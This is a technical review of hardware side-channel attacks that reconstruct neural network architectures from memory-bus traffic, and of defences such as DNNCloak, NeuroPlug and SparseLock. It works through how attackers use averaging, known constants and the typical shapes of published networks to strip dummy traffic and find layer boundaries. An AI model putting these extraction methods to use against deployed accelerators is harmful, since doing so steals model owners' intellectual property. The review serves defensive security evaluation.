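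Retraining the LSTMs might work better than even a retrained translator, because the altered networks differed from the originals by an average LER of only 0.1, which leaves little to translate. An attacker with the tool could balance several thousand random networks, record their traces and train the LSTMs on those. If the LSTMs then recovered the altered networks perfectly from their traces, the LER would be 0.1 without any translation. Balancing may have removed some of the information they need to do this, but the published tests don't show whether it did.

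### Newer attacks and newer networks

No one seems to have published a retest of NeuroUnlock, ReDLock or DNN-Alias in 2025 or 2026. The July 2026 survey by Mohammadi and colleagues reviews shuffling, noise and dummy operations as defences, but does not cover attacks that learn to reverse a rewriting. This matters because NeuroUnlock's translator was modest even for 2022, when most translation research already used transformers instead of LSTMs. An attacker today could use a much stronger sequence model, generate far more pairs and include the connections between layers. The 0.60 for ReDLock and the 0.9 for DNN-Alias come from tests against one weak attacker, and a better one might well get closer to the original.

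The closest recent experiment used compiled network files instead of memory traces. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2025), Zhong, Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who has the file and can run it one instruction at a time. They applied four general-purpose obfuscators to six networks, and an extended version of an existing attack still recovered the type and dimensions of 98.5% of the operations. These obfuscators mostly disguise branches and integer arithmetic, while a neural network consists largely of loops over floating-point numbers.

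Zhong and colleagues' own tool, NeuroShield, fuses operations into unusual combinations, inserts fake ones and reorders the arithmetic. It reduced the recovery rate to 3.03% for three vision models but only to 47.18% for three language models. They count an operation as recovered only if the attacker gets both its type and dimensions right, which is stricter than the LER. Both figures are for existing attacks, so they don't show how much an attacker who had studied NeuroShield could recover.

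In 2022 Ahmadi and colleagues named transformers and larger image sets as the next things to test, but the 2023 paper again used small image classifiers. Their attack, NeuroUnlock, might not carry over directly to large language models. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in GPU memory, commercial servers generally use CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels once and then replays it. This hides the order in which the servers start the layers, so NeuroUnlock wouldn't have the kernel-by-kernel trace it begins with. The memory traffic remains, however, so an attacker who could observe the addresses might still find the layers from their read-after-write dependencies.

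## Do dummy memory accesses and split layers survive repeated measurement?

A network rewritten with ReDLock or DNN-Alias leaves much the same trace every time it runs. Hardware can instead vary the traffic from run to run by making memory accesses that the network doesn't need (dummy accesses), keeping a changing share of the data on the chip, or cutting a layer into a random number of pieces. An attacker with a single trace then can't be sure how much of the traffic is genuine. But the network itself stays the same, so an attacker who records many runs can look for what they have in common.

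### Adding random noise

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested their attack, *DeepSniffer*, by changing the measurements of each kernel by random amounts of up to 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%. The average LER rose from 0.08 to 0.16, which in a 50-layer network would mean eight errors instead of four. The LSTM can still recognize many kernels whose data volumes are well off, probably because it also uses the order of the layers. Hu and colleagues concluded that dummy reads and writes would do little to stop the attack, and suggested false read-after-write dependencies as a more promising defence.

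The test understates what an attacker could do with repeated measurements. Averaging n independent traces divides the random error by √n, so 36 traces would reduce 30% noise to about 5%. However, the noise in the test was modest, and a defender could add much more.

Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, worked out that the number of measurements needed to attack cryptographic software grows roughly as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, the running times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and the attacker needs 1,000 measurements. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second makes the noise 100 times as large, so the attacker needs 100² × 1,000 = 10 million measurements. Kocher thought this was more than most attackers could collect, but still too small a margin for cryptography. The delays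 would also have to average several seconds.

The same rule applies to an attacker who averages memory traffic. If the defender doubles the spread of the dummy traffic, the attacker has to record four times as many runs. But the attacker has to record them only once, while the defender has to generate the extra traffic in every run for as long as the network is in use.

### Dummy accesses around the layer boundaries

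Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava (2019), in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used dummy accesses only near the boundaries between layers. At each boundary, their chip does the following:

1. It picks a window of memory cycles that includes the boundary and starts at a random point before it. The windows in their tests were 64 to 512 cycles long.
2. It takes the addresses that the network will use in that window, plus some others chosen at random, and rearranges their contents in a secret order. An observer sees the same sequence of reads and writes whatever the order is.
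3. During the window, it adds dummy accesses until it has read every one of these addresses once and written to every one once.

The compiler also scatters the network's data across memory in advance, so that neighbouring values no longer have neighbouring addresses.

The 2018 attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh works out a layer's sizes from the addresses the chip reads and writes. With this defence, some of those accesses are dummies, so counting them gives the attacker only an upper limit on the true sizes. Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated traces of four small networks with four to eight layers. Without protection, the attack left between one and eight possible architectures for each network. The full defence raised this number by many orders of magnitude, and each doubling of the window length multiplied it by a roughly constant factor. On average, the networks made 4.5% more memory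 accesses with the shortest windows and 39% more with the longest.

An attacker can ignore dummy writes that no later layer reads, because data the network never reads can't affect its output. Shrivastava and Sarangi illustrate this with a small version of VGG-16's first layer, in which the chip makes 1,568 genuine writes and 784 dummy ones. The next layer reads only the genuine data, so the attacker can discard the 784 dummy writes and recover the correct total.

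Their example simplifies the design it is meant to break. Liu and colleagues have the chip both read and write every shuffled address, so the attacker can't just discard whatever goes unread. Repeated measurement could still expose the boundaries if the chip picks a new window for every run. The true boundary lies inside all the windows, so it must lie where they overlap. With windows of W cycles, the overlap after n runs has an average length of

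2W / (n + 1).

With the longest windows (512 cycles), 100 runs would narrow the boundary's location to about 10 cycles. The defender could prevent this by choosing each window once and reusing it in every run.

A fixed window would still give little protection to a large layer. The attacker can count the genuine writes outside the windows exactly, so the only uncertainty comes from the windows at the start and end of the layer, which together contain at most 1,024 addresses. VGG-16's first layer writes 3,211,264 values, or 50,176 per channel, so an attacker who knows that the feature map is 224 pixels wide can still tell that it has 64 channels. Liu and colleagues point out that their defence adds relatively less traffic as layers get bigger, because the windows make up a smaller part of each layer. For the same reason, it leaves relatively less uncertainty about the layer's size.

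### How DNNCloak works

Che and Wang doubted that a few false dependencies would be enough, since an attacker could examine many traces and pick out the real dependencies. In 2022, they designed DNNCloak to hide four hints they considered critical, each with a different mechanism.

| Hint in the trace | How DNNCloak hides it |
|---|---|
| Read-after-write dependencies between layers | Divides layers into sublayers with false dependencies |
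| Amount of memory each layer uses | Keeps part of each output on the chip |
| Rate of memory accesses | Adds dummy accesses to pooling layers |
| Location of the filters | Randomizes the addresses |

Suppose the chip divides a layer into two sublayers. The first reads half of the input and writes half of the output. The second reads the other half of the input and also the first sublayer's output, which it doesn't need for its calculations. An observer sees the chip read data it has just written and concludes that a new layer has begun. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, the second sublayer also writes the first half of the output again along with its own half, so that the dummy data seem to be in use.

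The chip chooses the number of sublayers at random for each layer. The average is the divide rate, which Che and Wang set to 8, 16 or 32. All sublayers of a layer use the same filters, so the chip loads the filters once and keeps them until it finishes the layer.

Division alone wouldn't hide the size of a layer, because an attacker could add up the outputs of its sublayers. DNNCloak therefore keeps a random share of each output in an on-chip buffer of 16 or 32 kilobytes and writes the rest to memory. A small on-chip table records what the buffer holds, so that the next sublayer can fetch its input from both the buffer and memory. Che and Wang estimate that a sublayer of VGG-16 has feature maps of 32 to 192 kilobytes at a divide rate of 32, so the larger buffer could hold between a sixth and all of these data.

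Convolutional layers access memory about three times as often as pooling layers, so the chip hides the difference by adding two dummy accesses for every genuine one during pooling. Pooling takes up little of the total running time in most networks, which limits the overhead.

### Counting the possible networks

Che and Wang measure the protection by the number of structures that an attacker would have to consider for AlexNet.

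| Divide rate | Possible structures |
|---|---|
| No division | 24 |
| 8 | 5.53 × 10⁸ |
| 16 | 8.94 × 10¹⁰ |
| 32 | 1.28 × 10¹³ |

If each candidate took an hour to train, an attacker could test 24 in a day, but testing 1.28 × 10¹³ would take about 1.5 billion years. The candidates with many layers also reached a lower accuracy after training.

The paper doesn't give a formula for these numbers, but a simple one reproduces the last three. AlexNet has eight layers, so a divide rate of R produces 8R sublayers on average. To restore the original layers, the attacker has to decide which 7 of the 8R − 1 gaps between sublayers are true layer boundaries. The number of ways to do this is

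C(8R − 1, 7),

which for R = 32 is C(255, 7) = 1.28 × 10¹³.

The 24 in the first row is a different quantity, the number of sets of dimensions that fit the trace once the attacker knows where each layer begins. The attacker would face that ambiguity too, so the total could be higher. But the formula also assumes that the attacker has no evidence about which gaps are the true boundaries.

### Three ways to remove the noise

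In 2024 Shrivastava and Sarangi argued that all such defences share a basic weakness. If X is the true amount of traffic for a layer and N the noise that the defence adds, the attacker observes

Y = X + N.

X is the same in every run, because the network doesn't change. Their attacker can run the network any number of times, on as many devices as necessary and with any input. The attacker also sees the encrypted data on the bus and knows every constant built into the hardware. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe three attacks, each of which goes further than the one before:

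- A statistical attack collects many values of Y and takes their average or their minimum. If the noise has an average or a minimum of zero, the result is X.
- A known-constant attack deals with noise that doesn't average out to zero. The attacker subtracts its average, which counts as known if it is built into the hardware.
- A side-information attack discards sizes that would be unusual in a real network. The attacker learns what is usual from published networks of the same kind.

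Their example is the input of VGG-16's first layer, with its 150,528 values. The attacker measures an average of 173,044 and knows that the average noise is 22,400. Subtracting it gives

173,044 − 22,400 = 150,644,

which is 116 too high, an error of less than 0.1%.

Side information removes the remaining error. If the input is known to be a square colour image, dividing the estimated number of values by three and taking the square root gives a width of 224.09, which rounds to the correct width of 224. A width of 225 would imply 151,875 values, so the estimate could have been off by about 670 in either direction and still have given a width of 224. An attacker who supplies the images already knows their size, so the method matters more for the layers inside the network.

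The number of runs this takes depends on how the noise varies. If it is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 44,800, it has the same average of 22,400 and a standard deviation of about 12,900. An attacker would then need about 1,500 runs to be 95% sure of an average within 670 of the true value. Using the minimum instead takes only about 200 runs for a 95% chance that at least one contained fewer than 670 dummy values, and the attacker doesn't need to know the average noise. Doubling the range of the noise would quadruple the number of runs needed for the average but only double it for the minimum.

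DNNCloak's buffer removes traffic instead of adding it, so an attacker would use the maximum measurement or correct the average upwards. If a sublayer outputs 100,352 bytes and the chip fills a uniformly random share of a 32,768-byte buffer, the average traffic is 83,968 bytes. An attacker who knows the buffer size can add half of it to recover the original 100,352. Che and Wang made the share random because an attacker could easily work out a constant one, but this protects only against someone with few measurements.

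Defenders have also considered deriving the noise from the input or from tiny physical differences between chips. If the noise depends on the chip, the attacker can measure several devices. If it depends on the input, it stays the same whenever the attacker repeats that input, so repetition alone doesn't remove it, but the attacker can use different inputs. The attacker doesn't need to control these inputs. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025), on attacks that measure an FPGA's power consumption, describes averaging traces from whatever random inputs the victim processes.

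### What published networks give away

Shrivastava and Sarangi found that layer sizes in well-known networks mostly have the form M² × N, where M is large and, in the first few layers, N is comparatively small. Such numbers are non-square-free, meaning they are divisible by a square larger than 1. Checking only for this property is a weak test because about 39% of all whole numbers have it, including the wrong estimate of 150,644 (2² × 37,661). The attacker also has to require realistic widths and channel counts.

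Side information can be very powerful under those constraints. Every feature map from VGG-16's convolutional and pooling layers has a width of 7 times a power of two and a power-of-two number of channels, so it always contains 49 × 2ᵐ values for some whole number m. The possible sizes run from 25,088 to 3,211,264, each twice the one before.

An attacker who expects this pattern can round the observed traffic down to the nearest size on the list. This gives the right answer from a single run unless the dummy traffic is at least as large as the real traffic. Noise of 22,400 would add only 3% to a feature map of 802,816 values. The size alone doesn't determine the dimensions, since 802,816 could be 64 channels of 112 × 112 or 256 channels of 56 × 56, but that ambiguity exists without any defence. A network with unusual dimensions would be harder to attack this way.

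### Defences that don't change between runs

The equation Y = X + N fits some defences better than others. Shrivastava and Sarangi use the noise of 22,400 to represent NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, and treat it as a constant built into the hardware. But these tools rewrite the network before it runs, and the rewritten network moves the same data every time. Averaging its traces therefore gives the attacker a more precise measurement of the rewritten architecture, not the original.

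A chip designer could not leak how a layer was altered, because the tools choose the changes separately for each network. An attacker would have to learn from examples how the tools tend to alter layers, as NeuroUnlock does, or use the connections between the pieces of a split layer. Repeated measurement is therefore most dangerous to defences that draw new random numbers for every run. A fixed rewriting of the network avoids this danger, but the attacker can study a single clean trace for as long as necessary.

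### Finding the false dependencies

Before an attacker can average the traffic of a layer protected by DNNCloak, they have to know which sublayers belong to it. Shrivastava and Sarangi work this out by comparing the contents of each memory address before and after a write. When the second sublayer writes the first one's output again, the contents of many addresses stay the same. This rarely happens in ordinary networks, so the attacker can treat these writes as dummies and ignore the dependencies they create.

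They state that the comparison works even if the chip encrypts both data and addresses with the same key. That is true if the same value at the same address always looks the same after encryption. But Che and Wang specify counter-mode encryption, in which the chip XORs each value with a string of bits (a pad) that it never reuses. XOR gives 1 wherever the bits differ, so if the value is 1011, the observer sees 1101 with a pad of 0110 and 0111 with a new pad of 1100. If the chip used a new pad for every write of a feature map, the observer would see a change at every address, even where the value stayed the same.

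The attack on the false dependencies therefore depends on how the chip encrypts feature maps. It would work with a simpler form of encryption, or if the chip saved time by leaving data that hadn't changed as they were. Shrivastava and Sarangi don't address the counter-mode case.

An observer may be able to get around this obstacle by watching how the chip reads filters. DNNCloak loads a layer's filters once and keeps them on the chip for all of that layer's sublayers. The observer should therefore see a burst of reads from addresses that the chip never writes to when each real layer starts, but not when its later sublayers start. Randomizing the addresses scatters these reads but doesn't hide that they are reads, and repeated runs would show which addresses the chip never writes to. If the filters were too large to keep on the chip, the chip would have to read them again for each sublayer,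 which would also show that the sublayers belong together.

No one seems to have tested whether repeated measurement defeats dummy memory accesses and split layers. If it does, the attacker could find the seven true layer boundaries in AlexNet without trying any of the 1.28 × 10¹³ ways to group the sublayers.

### Were the defences really broken?

Shrivastava and Sarangi report breaking all six defences they examined, each in 60,000 runs or fewer. The six include NeurObfuscator, ObfuNAS, DNNCloak and the design by Liu and colleagues. The other two encrypt only part of the data and leave much of the access pattern visible.

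They estimate that the attack would take at most 8 to 10 hours on a real 7-nanometre chip, or about half a second per run. Their conclusion gives the same time for "current machines", but they didn't have such a chip. They used one simulator for the accelerator and another for the memory, connected by their own program, which generated the traces.

Even so, a camera that classifies 30 images per second would complete 60,000 runs in 33 minutes, and an attacker with a probe on its memory bus would only have to record the traffic. Limiting requests per user wouldn't help against someone who owns the device.

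The traces used to test the defences were also synthetic. Che and Wang recorded the accesses of programs running on an ordinary processor and fed them into a memory simulator, and Liu and colleagues wrote a simulator for their four networks. On a real bus, the attacker would miss some accesses and record others at slightly the wrong time. More runs would reduce random errors but not consistent ones, such as missing data that the cache always keeps off the bus.

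Shrivastava and Sarangi had a reason to present the older defences as weak, because they were also proposing a rival, NeuroPlug, which compresses the feature maps so that the traffic is no longer just the true size plus noise. They don't report how many runs each attack took or how close each one came to the true architecture, so it is hard to tell how completely the older defences failed.

Their measurements of DNNCloak gave mixed results. They compared the network's hidden dimensions with the quantities an attacker can observe, and with random data that reveal nothing.

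| Measure | DNNCloak | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, memory traffic | 0.923 | 0.211 |
| Correlation, write-to-read distance | 0.781 | 0.298 |
| Fisher information, memory traffic | 0.038 | 0.123 |
| Fisher information, write-to-read distance | 0.236 | 0.430 |

A correlation of 0.923 means that a straight line through the data would account for 85% of the variation, so DNNCloak's traffic still reveals a lot. But judged by Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observer can estimate a hidden quantity, DNNCloak leaks even less than random data. Correlation and Fisher information give such different results that neither should count as proof of security or of failure. Shrivastava and Sarangi accept that DNNCloak protects well against address-based attacks, and base their case against it on timing and known constants.

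The evidence is strongest against simple additive noise, because the attack follows from basic statistics and doesn't depend on a particular simulator. It is weaker against DNNCloak's false dependencies, where the result depends on the encryption. Neither defense seems to have been retested in 2025 or 2026.

### Why a large number of candidates can be misleading

Shrivastava and Sarangi note that an attacker's best strategy is to try candidates in order from most to least likely. The number of candidates the attacker must try therefore depends on where the true network ranks in that order, not on how many candidates there are.

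Suppose an attacker has narrowed each of VGG-16's 16 layers with weights down to four possible sets of dimensions, which leaves 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible networks. Suppose also that the most likely set is right 90% of the time in each layer, independently of the others. The attacker's first guess at the whole network is then right with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. The attacker can next try the 48 networks that differ from the first guess in a single layer. Together, these 49 guesses have a 51% chance of including the true network.

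The attacker can't check one layer at a time, because the only test is to train the whole network and measure its accuracy. This favours the defender, since each guess takes a lot of computation. But 49 training runs are feasible, while 4.3 billion are not, and the number of candidates is the same in both cases.

DNNCloak's 1.28 × 10¹³ structures are also far from equally likely. One gives each of AlexNet's first seven layers a single sublayer and the eighth 249, which a divide rate of 32 is unlikely to produce. If the chip divided each layer into between 24 and 40 sublayers, only about 197 million groupings would add up to 256 sublayers. That is still too many to train, but 65,000 times fewer than the published count.

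Coron and Kizhvatov found a similar problem with random delays in embedded software, where an existing measure of security was misleading, and replaced it with one based directly on the number of recordings an attacker needs to break the device. A comparable test for DNNCloak would give an attacker the design and a fixed number of runs, then count how many networks they had to train before finding the right one. If the attacker could identify the true boundaries and average out the buffering, that number would be at most 24 for AlexNet, whatever the divide rate.

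## Can compression stop the attacker from averaging out the noise?

An attacker can average out dummy traffic because the real volume underneath it, X, is the same in every run. NeuroPlug, the 2024 design by Shrivastava and Sarangi, also multiplies X by a number that the attacker doesn't know. The chip compresses its data before writing them to memory, so an observer sees

Y = CX + N,

where C is the compressed size as a fraction of the original and N is the amount of dummy data. Averaging many runs on the same image removes the random part of N but leaves CX, which says little about X unless the attacker also knows C.

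### One measurement, many possible sizes

Suppose the attacker has removed all the noise and learned that a feature map takes up 100,352 bytes. Each value takes one byte before compression, so on a chip that doesn't compress, the map has 100,352 values. But Shrivastava and Sarangi found that nine well-known networks compress by factors of 1.5 to 40. If the attacker knows only this range, the map could have anywhere from 150,528 to 4,014,080 values, which leaves almost 3.9 million possibilities.

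An attacker who knows what networks usually look like can narrow this down. Of the 49 × 2ᵐ sizes that occur in VGG-16, five fit the measurement: 200,704, 401,408, 802,816, 1,605,632 and 3,211,264. They correspond to compression by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

More images don't settle which size is right. If a second image produces 80,282 bytes, the attacker learns that it compresses to four fifths of the size of the first. The uncompressed data could be 200,704 values, compressed to 40% instead of 50%, or 802,816 values, compressed to 10% instead of 12.5%.

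### From memory to the chip and back

NeuroPlug cuts each feature map into tiles and arranges them along a single line, which Shrivastava and Sarangi call a space-filling curve. The line runs through all the channels of one patch of the image, then the next patch in the same row, and then the following rows. The chip compresses the tiles in this order and packs them into bins of 60 kilobytes. A tile can span two bins, and the chip leaves some space in the bins empty. A short table at the start of each bin records where its tiles begin.

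The eighth convolution of VGG-16, for example, has an input of 256 channels of 28 × 28, or 200,704 values. If these values compress to half their size, they fill most of two bins.

1. The chip reads both bins in full and decrypts them.
2. It finds the tiles with the help of the tables and decompresses them.
3. The layer's 1.2 million weights don't fit on the chip together, so it loads the filters in groups and finishes the output channels of one group before it loads the next. The input stays on the chip the whole time.
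4. It applies ReLU before anything leaves the chip.
5. The output has 401,408 values. If they compress to 40%, they take up 160,563 bytes. The chip packs them into three bins with some gaps, encrypts the bins, and writes them in the order in which the next layer will read them.

An observer sees the chip read two bins and a series of filter bins, and write three bins, all at regular intervals. Compression distorts the volume and the write-to-read distance. The observer cannot infer anything about the number of output channels from the access count, because the chip reads the input only once.

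If neither the input nor the filters fit on the chip, the chip has to reread the filters for each part of the input, and the number of repetitions would reveal the input's size. NeuroPlug therefore stores a secret number of copies of the filters one after another, so that rereading them looks like reading a longer list of filters.

Compression can itself leak information through time and size. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks on Memory Compression* (2021) found that decompression time varied with the data for most if not all of the algorithms it tested, which was enough to extract secrets from database software within minutes. NeuroPlug avoids this timing leak by spending as long on every bin as it would on a bin with the maximum number of tiles.

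*Debreach* (2019) explains how compressed size can leak a secret. If a program compresses a secret, 1234567, together with text that an attacker supplies, then 12345 compresses better than 12344 because more of it matches the secret. The attacker can guess the secret one character at a time by watching the size of the encrypted result. The user of a neural network also supplies part of what the chip compresses, since every feature map depends on the input image.

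The dummy data have a constant part, α, and a part that varies between runs. Shrivastava and Sarangi accept that an attacker can isolate the runs in which the varying part is zero, which leaves Y = CX + α. They therefore include α and the range of the varying part in the secret key.

### Counting the networks that remain

The attacker's problem is now to find X = (Y − α) / C without knowing α or C. Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate how long this would take an attacker who guesses as well as possible:

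1. The attacker assigns probabilities to the values of α and C, using known networks as a guide.
2. Each pair of values implies a size X. Adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that imply the same size gives the probability of that size. (The paper does this with the Mellin transform, a mathematical tool for products of random quantities.)
3. The attacker keeps only sizes divisible by a square larger than 1 and gives each of them the probability of its discarded neighbours.
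4. The attacker sorts the sizes from most to least likely. The position of the true size in this list is its rank.
5. Multiplying the ranks of all the layers gives the size of the search.

For a network with three layers of ranks 1,000, 2,000 and 500, the search would cover a billion combinations. The published figures are about 10²⁶ combinations for AlexNet, 10⁷⁰ for VGG-16 and 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet-18. VGG-16 has 16 layers of weights, so its figure implies an average rank of about 24,000 per layer.

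The ResNet-18 figure of 10¹⁹⁶ doesn't fit the method. Spread over 18 layers, it implies an average rank of about 77 billion, but the network's largest feature map has only 802,816 values. The simulations use compression factors between 1.5 and 40 and at most 8,000 bytes of dummy data, so the attacker would have to consider at most about 22 million sizes for that map. Even if all 18 layers were that large, the total would be only about 10¹³². The reported total must include something other than one volume per layer, but the paper doesn't explain what.

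The paper also has a smaller discrepancy for VGG-16. The five layer sizes it uses to illustrate the ranking match the inputs of VGG-11, a shallower network in the same family, except for one misprinted digit.

Shrivastava and Sarangi also calculated the size of the search for VGG-16 with only the secret dummy data and no compression, and got about 10²⁶ networks. Nobody could train that many either, so by this measure a secret α would be enough without compression. The additional factor of 10⁴⁴ from compression matters only if the attacker can avoid most of the search.

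### Can the attacker avoid most of the search?

If the layers are independent, multiplying the ranks is reasonable and even understates the attacker's work. The attacker would try every combination in which each layer's guess ranks at least as high as the true size before trying the true network, because each of those combinations is at least as likely.

But the layers of real networks are closely related. In VGG-16, each convolution after the first keeps the size of the feature map, doubles it, or, when pooling follows, reduces it to a quarter. An attacker who expected this pattern and knew the size of the first convolution's output would have three options for each of the other 12 convolutions, or 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. The measured traffic would eliminate many of them. An unusual network would be much harder to find this way, but AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are all published designs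 that an attacker would probably try early.

The same objection applies to large language models. Shrivastava and Sarangi say that NeuroPlug also works for transformers, but they leave out the results on the grounds that the models' size makes the attacker's search enormous. But most transformers repeat the same block dozens of times. An attacker who works out the dimensions of one block knows the dimensions of them all, so the number of blocks adds little to the search.

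Skip connections (the shortcuts in ResNets) reduce the uncertainty further. The chip has to read an earlier feature map again, and the paper acknowledges that this reveals the connection. It argues that the source is hard to identify because NeuroPlug can also split and fuse layers to blur their boundaries. But the addresses show when the chip wrote the bins it is now reading. Feature maps that are added together must also have the same dimensions, so the attacker doesn't have to guess each map's dimensions separately.

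The estimate also assumes that the attacker can't check one layer at a time. This assumption matters because an attack through a different side channel works layer by layer. According to NC State, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues published the attack, TPUXtract, in December 2024. It recovers a network from the electromagnetic emissions of a commercial AI chip. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes how the attack compares the first layer's emissions with a database, picks the closest match, and uses it to choose 5,000 candidates for the second layer. The attack repeats this process through the last layer, and the copy was 99.91% accurate.

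For a network with 16 layers and 5,000 candidates for each, checking each layer separately takes 80,000 comparisons. If the attacker could check only complete networks, there would be 5,000¹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, combinations. NeuroPlug's threat model excludes attacks that measure electromagnetic emissions or power consumption. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that several attacks of both kinds have recovered architectures, so a device whose owner worries about physical access would need other protection as well.

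### How uncertain is the compression?

C may be less uncertain than its range of 1.5 to 40 suggests. The range covers nine networks, including pruned and quantized versions, and Shrivastava and Sarangi found that the attacker's task is hardest if every value in it is equally likely. But in their simulations, compression reduced memory traffic by an average factor of 2.52, close to the bottom of the range. An attacker who knows the chip's compression method could measure typical factors for each kind of layer. In the example with 100,352 bytes, narrowing the range to between 1.5 and 3 would leave only one of the five candidates, 200,704, which is the correct size.

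The attacker can also influence C through the choice of image. A chip can't usefully compress random noise, so an image that keeps the feature maps irregular would bring C closer to 1. Since compressed data take up no more space than the original, the highest traffic over many images, minus α, gives a minimum for X. An entirely black image should lower C, because most channels would contain nearly the same value everywhere and compress to almost nothing. The remaining traffic would then be close to α.

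Shrivastava and Sarangi recognize this danger for the first few layers, where the attacker knows most about the data. They mix secret dummy data into the first layer's tiles before compressing them, which makes even a black image look irregular. For deeper layers, they argue that an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't predict how changing the image will affect C. That is probably true of small changes, but they don't report a test with images chosen to compress especially well or badly.

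### The case studies

The paper tests NeuroPlug against the 2018 attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh and against HuffDuff, a newer attack that works on chips that don't store zeros. HuffDuff uses images that are black except for a single bright pixel. With a filter of width 3, a pixel in the middle of a row affects three outputs, but a pixel at the edge affects only two. With a filter of width 5, a pixel affects five outputs in the middle, four next to the edge and three at the edge. The attacker moves the pixel across the image and infers the filter's width from how the number of non-zero values changes.

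HuffDuff compares traces with each other, so a constant α cancels out. The fixed size of the bins offers more protection, because one or two extra values rarely change the number of bins. The random gaps can partly undo this. If the data and the constant gap together take up 118,000 bytes, they always fit into two bins of 60,000, so the observer learns only that the total is at most 120,000. With an added random gap that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8,000 bytes, the chip needs a third bin whenever that gap exceeds 2,000 bytes, which happens in 75% of runs. An observer who knew the range of the gap could use that percentage to estimate the original 118,000 bytes, with a typical error of about 110 bytes after 1,000 runs. NeuroPlug keeps the range secret, but the observer could still tell which of two images produced more data. This works only when the total is close to the limit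 of a bin.

Shrivastava and Sarangi collected 2,048 traces of VGG-16 and found that the traces revealed about as little as random data. Their Fisher information, for example, was within 6% of that of a random source. But the researchers had allowed up to 60,000 runs, about 29 times as many, to break the older defences. They also applied a runs test, which checks whether a sequence switches between high and low values as often as chance would predict. NeuroPlug passed with a p-value of 0.41, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as non-random. A sequence can pass this test and still reveal the size of a layer. If large layers produced random numbers around 2,000 and small layers produced random numbers around 1,000, each sequence would pass, but an attacker could tell them apart by their averages.

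For the 2018 attack, they measured how closely the traffic follows the network's hidden dimensions. The table includes their earlier design, SparseLock, and also reports mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

| Measure | SparseLock | NeuroPlug | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, memory traffic | 0.566 | 0.243 | 0.211 |
| Correlation, write-to-read distance | 0.400 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
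| Mutual information, memory traffic | 0.749 | 0.436 | 0.234 |
| Mutual information, write-to-read distance | 0.331 | 0.456 | 0.324 |

By correlation, NeuroPlug is almost as good as random data, and far better than DNNCloak with its 0.923 for memory traffic. The mutual information is less reassuring. For memory traffic it is nearly twice that of random data, which suggests that the traffic depends on the dimensions in a way that a straight line doesn't capture. (Truly random data should score zero, so the 0.234 probably comes from estimating the measure with a limited sample.)

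Cryptographers use a stricter standard. *TENNOR* (2026) defines a computation as oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public information, so that an observer with realistic computing power can't distinguish any two inputs of the same length. To hide architectures this well, the chip would have to produce the same pattern of bins for every permitted network, padding small layers to the size of the largest. NeuroPlug doesn't do this, and a layer with ten times as much data will usually fill more bins. Compression also makes the traffic depend on the user's image, which doesn't happen on a simpler chip without compression, so the number of bins could reveal something about what the image contains.

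As a final check, Shrivastava and Sarangi trained the attacker's nine best guesses for a CIFAR-10 classifier and got accuracies of 10–20%. Choosing one of the ten classes at random would give 10%. Ordinary convolutional networks do far better even with arbitrary layer sizes, so the result suggests that the guesses were unworkable designs that a sensible attacker would have discarded.

No one seems to have published an attack on NeuroPlug, or an independent test of it, in 2025 or 2026. A good test would let the attacker run thousands of known networks on the same chip with different keys and train a model to infer the layer sizes from the bins.

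### The earlier design

*SparseLock (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023)* already combined compression with 60-kilobyte bins. When the next tile doesn't fit in the current bin, the chip fills the remaining space with encrypted zeros and puts the whole tile in a new bin. SparseLock adds no random gaps, which Shrivastava and Sarangi considered unnecessary in practice.

The security argument for SparseLock relies on the inverse bin-packing problem, which is the problem of working out what a set of bins contains. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. But this is weak evidence that SparseLock is secure, because the attacker doesn't need to know which tile is in which bin. The number of bins already indicates how much compressed data a layer has. NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases, and the layers of a neural network are much more regular.

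| Network | Search with SparseLock | Search with NeuroPlug |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ | about 10⁷⁰ |
| ResNet-18 | 5.1 × 10⁹⁶ | about 10¹⁹⁶ |

By these figures, NeuroPlug would be much weaker than its predecessor for VGG-16 and much stronger for ResNet-18. Nothing in the two designs explains this reversal, so the papers must have counted differently, and their exponents can't be used to compare the defences. HuffDuff reduces the search to between 40 and 70 candidates on an unprotected chip, and the SparseLock paper describes its figures as a return to roughly the original search space. NeuroPlug's figures are supposed to account for what an attacker knows about typical networks.

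### If the key gets out

NeuroPlug needs a trusted part of the processor, such as Intel's SGX, to receive the model and its key. Before the owner sends them, the processor provides a signed proof that it is genuine and protected, a step called attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can forge this proof. They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts to build a memory-bus probe for current server processors, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. With this probe, they extracted the attestation keys of Intel machines that counted as fully up to date.

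An attacker with such a key could pose as a protected device and ask the owner for the model. The model file contains the architecture, so the attacker would not need to analyse a memory trace. The attack requires more than passive observation, since Chuang and colleagues also modified the operating system to route the data they wanted past their probe. It also exploits the way these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which the older SGX for personal computers did not do.

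Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from what their products protect against, but NeuroPlug's threat model includes both a hostile operating system and someone with a probe on the memory bus. Putting memory inside the same package as the processor would make the bus much harder to reach, and Lee and colleagues note that some GPU security designs already treat such memory as trusted.

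## What does the attacker lose by recovering the wrong architecture?

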